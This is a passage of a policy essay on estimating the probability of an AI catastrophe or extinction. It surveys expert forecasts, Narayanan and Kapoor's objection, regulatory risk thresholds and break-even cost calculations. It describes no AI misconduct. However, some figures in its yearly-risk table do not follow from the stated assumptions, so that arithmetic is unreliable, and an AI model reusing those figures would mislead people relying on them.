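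The figures are also a weaker guide to expected deaths than they seem. A catastrophe could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, 1 million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $14.2 trillion, so the $100 billion threshold is far lower. Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert could therefore expect an AI catastrophe by 2030 without expecting many deaths.

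Caution is also warranted because these figures are averages, which a few very high answers can dominate. The reported 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts' answers may differ far more.

Forecasts of deadlier events are much lower. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It asked the experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median answers depended on how fast AI improved:

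| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The risk estimates for the two scenarios differ more than twelvefold by 2030, and fivefold by 2050 and 2100.

The institute also asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, which is closer to the American laws' definition of a catastrophe. The median estimate of its probability by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. All three groups considered such an event a serious possibility, but the gap between 35% and 70% is large.

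The disagreement about the worst outcomes is larger. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

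*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. They may underestimate the danger because they do not know the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study AI safety, so the survey does not show which group is better calibrated.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

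The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents, but extinction by AI doesn't belong to any obvious group of events. Another is to use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but no such theory predicts what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that looks more scientific because it has a number attached.

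Superforecasters' records mostly concern more ordinary events, so they do not solve the problem. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a rare event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001, and one who said 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although one forecast was a hundred times the other. It would take a very large number of such forecasts to tell which forecaster was right.

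Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can assess, and that an expert's unsupported intuition is not such a reason. They prefer policies, such as better protection against cyberattacks, that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about extinction.

This is a strong objection to treating 20% or 0.12% as a measurement. De Finetti would reply that a probability is only ever a degree of belief. That reply justifies using either figure to state what someone believes, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt that figure.

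Supporters of numerical estimates have two better replies. The first comes from the nuclear industry. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that critics disputed the probabilities in a 1975 American study of reactor safety. But the study also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults of that kind. The study was therefore useful even to people who didn't trust its totals. The comparison has limits, because engineers could test valves and pumps separately, whereas nobody has comparable data on the steps that might lead to human extinction.

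Koessler and colleagues make the other reply, that companies cannot avoid accepting some level of risk. A company that releases a model has decided that the model's risks are acceptable, whether or not it says so. If it refuses to give a figure, the public cannot tell whether it accepted a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million.

This reply is right about the decision, but it doesn't show that the company has a particular probability in mind. Someone may decide to carry an umbrella without estimating the chance of rain. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept that every policy involves some risk and still prefer one that works reasonably well whatever the probability is. The reply is more convincing when no such policy exists, such as when a company must either release a model or withhold it.

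### What the public would accept

Even a perfect estimate would not tell a regulator where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually set limits by looking at the risks people take in daily life, copying other industries, or comparing costs and benefits. Most seem to copy other industries.

The risks people accept in daily life are a poor guide to setting a limit on AI risk, because people choose many of those risks. Someone who never uses AI would still be exposed to an AI catastrophe.

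Opinion polls have mostly not asked people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is or how much risk they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard students agreed in a survey the following year. A regulator can't get a risk estimate or a limit from these answers. Someone could agree because they think the risk is 10% and would accept 1%, or because they think it is 1 in 10,000 and would accept none.

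Companies could ask people directly which risks are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they do, and gave one developer a score of 0% after finding no evidence that it had asked the public or sought guidance from regulators. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, because the public bears much of the risk.

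People's answers to a survey of acceptable risk can change with the wording, as happened in the studies of disasters, and many respondents may not distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1 million. It would probably work better to ask people to compare AI with familiar risks and to consider what they might lose if developers slowed down.

### Decisions that do not need an exact figure

Whether the experts' disagreement matters depends on the decision. The table below converts four of the forecasts into yearly risks. It assumes that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years and a population of 8.2 billion, that an existential catastrophe kills everyone, and that the catastrophe in the 2026 survey kills exactly 10%. The last column values a 1% reduction in the yearly risk at $14.2 million per expected death prevented.

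| Forecast for 2100 | Average person's yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Value of a 1% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 0.12% | 1 in 62,500 | 131,000 | $19 billion |
| Median expert, slow progress, 2% | 1 in 37,500 | 219,000 | $31 billion |
| Median expert, rapid progress, 10% | 1 in 7,500 | 1.1 million | $155 billion |
| Concerned group, 20% | 1 in 375 | 22 million | $3.1 trillion |

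All four forecasts put the risk well above 1 in 1 million a year, so none of them would make the risk from AI as a whole "broadly acceptable" by the standard for a British nuclear plant. But only the two higher forecasts exceed 1 in 10,000 a year, so the assessors would disagree about whether the risk is "unacceptable".

A safety programme that costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk by 1% would be worth the money on every forecast in the table. A programme that costs $100 billion a year for the same reduction would be worth it only on the two higher forecasts. A government could therefore approve the cheaper programme without settling the dispute, but not the more expensive one.

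Nobody has measured whether a programme would reduce the risk by 1%, and most of the world's governments would use a lower value for a statistical life. An official can allow for this by working out how high the risk must be for the programme to break even:

break-even chance of extinction = $1 billion ÷ (8.2 billion × 1% × $14.2 million)

This comes to about 1 in 1.2 million a year. The official then has to judge only whether the chance is higher, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that nobody knows even this much. Their objection would matter less if the programme also protected hospitals from ordinary cyberattacks, because its benefits would not depend entirely on a forecast of extinction.

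Assessors can also agree about relative changes in risk when they disagree about the total risk. Suppose one thinks that publishing a model for anyone to copy adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, and another thinks it adds 1 in 100,000. If both believe that keeping the model on the company's own servers would halve that risk, they can agree that doing so is safer. They may still disagree about whether the extra safety justifies withholding the model from researchers.

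A strict limit for individual models requires much better estimates. Suppose a regulator allows each model to add up to a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction per year, and 100 models contribute equally to the total risk. Each model would add about 1 in 6 million and pass under the sceptical group's forecast, but would add about 1 in 37,500 and fail under the concerned group's. In reality the models would contribute unequally, so assessors would also have to estimate each one's share. With the present estimates, whether a model passed would depend mainly on which assessor the regulator chose.
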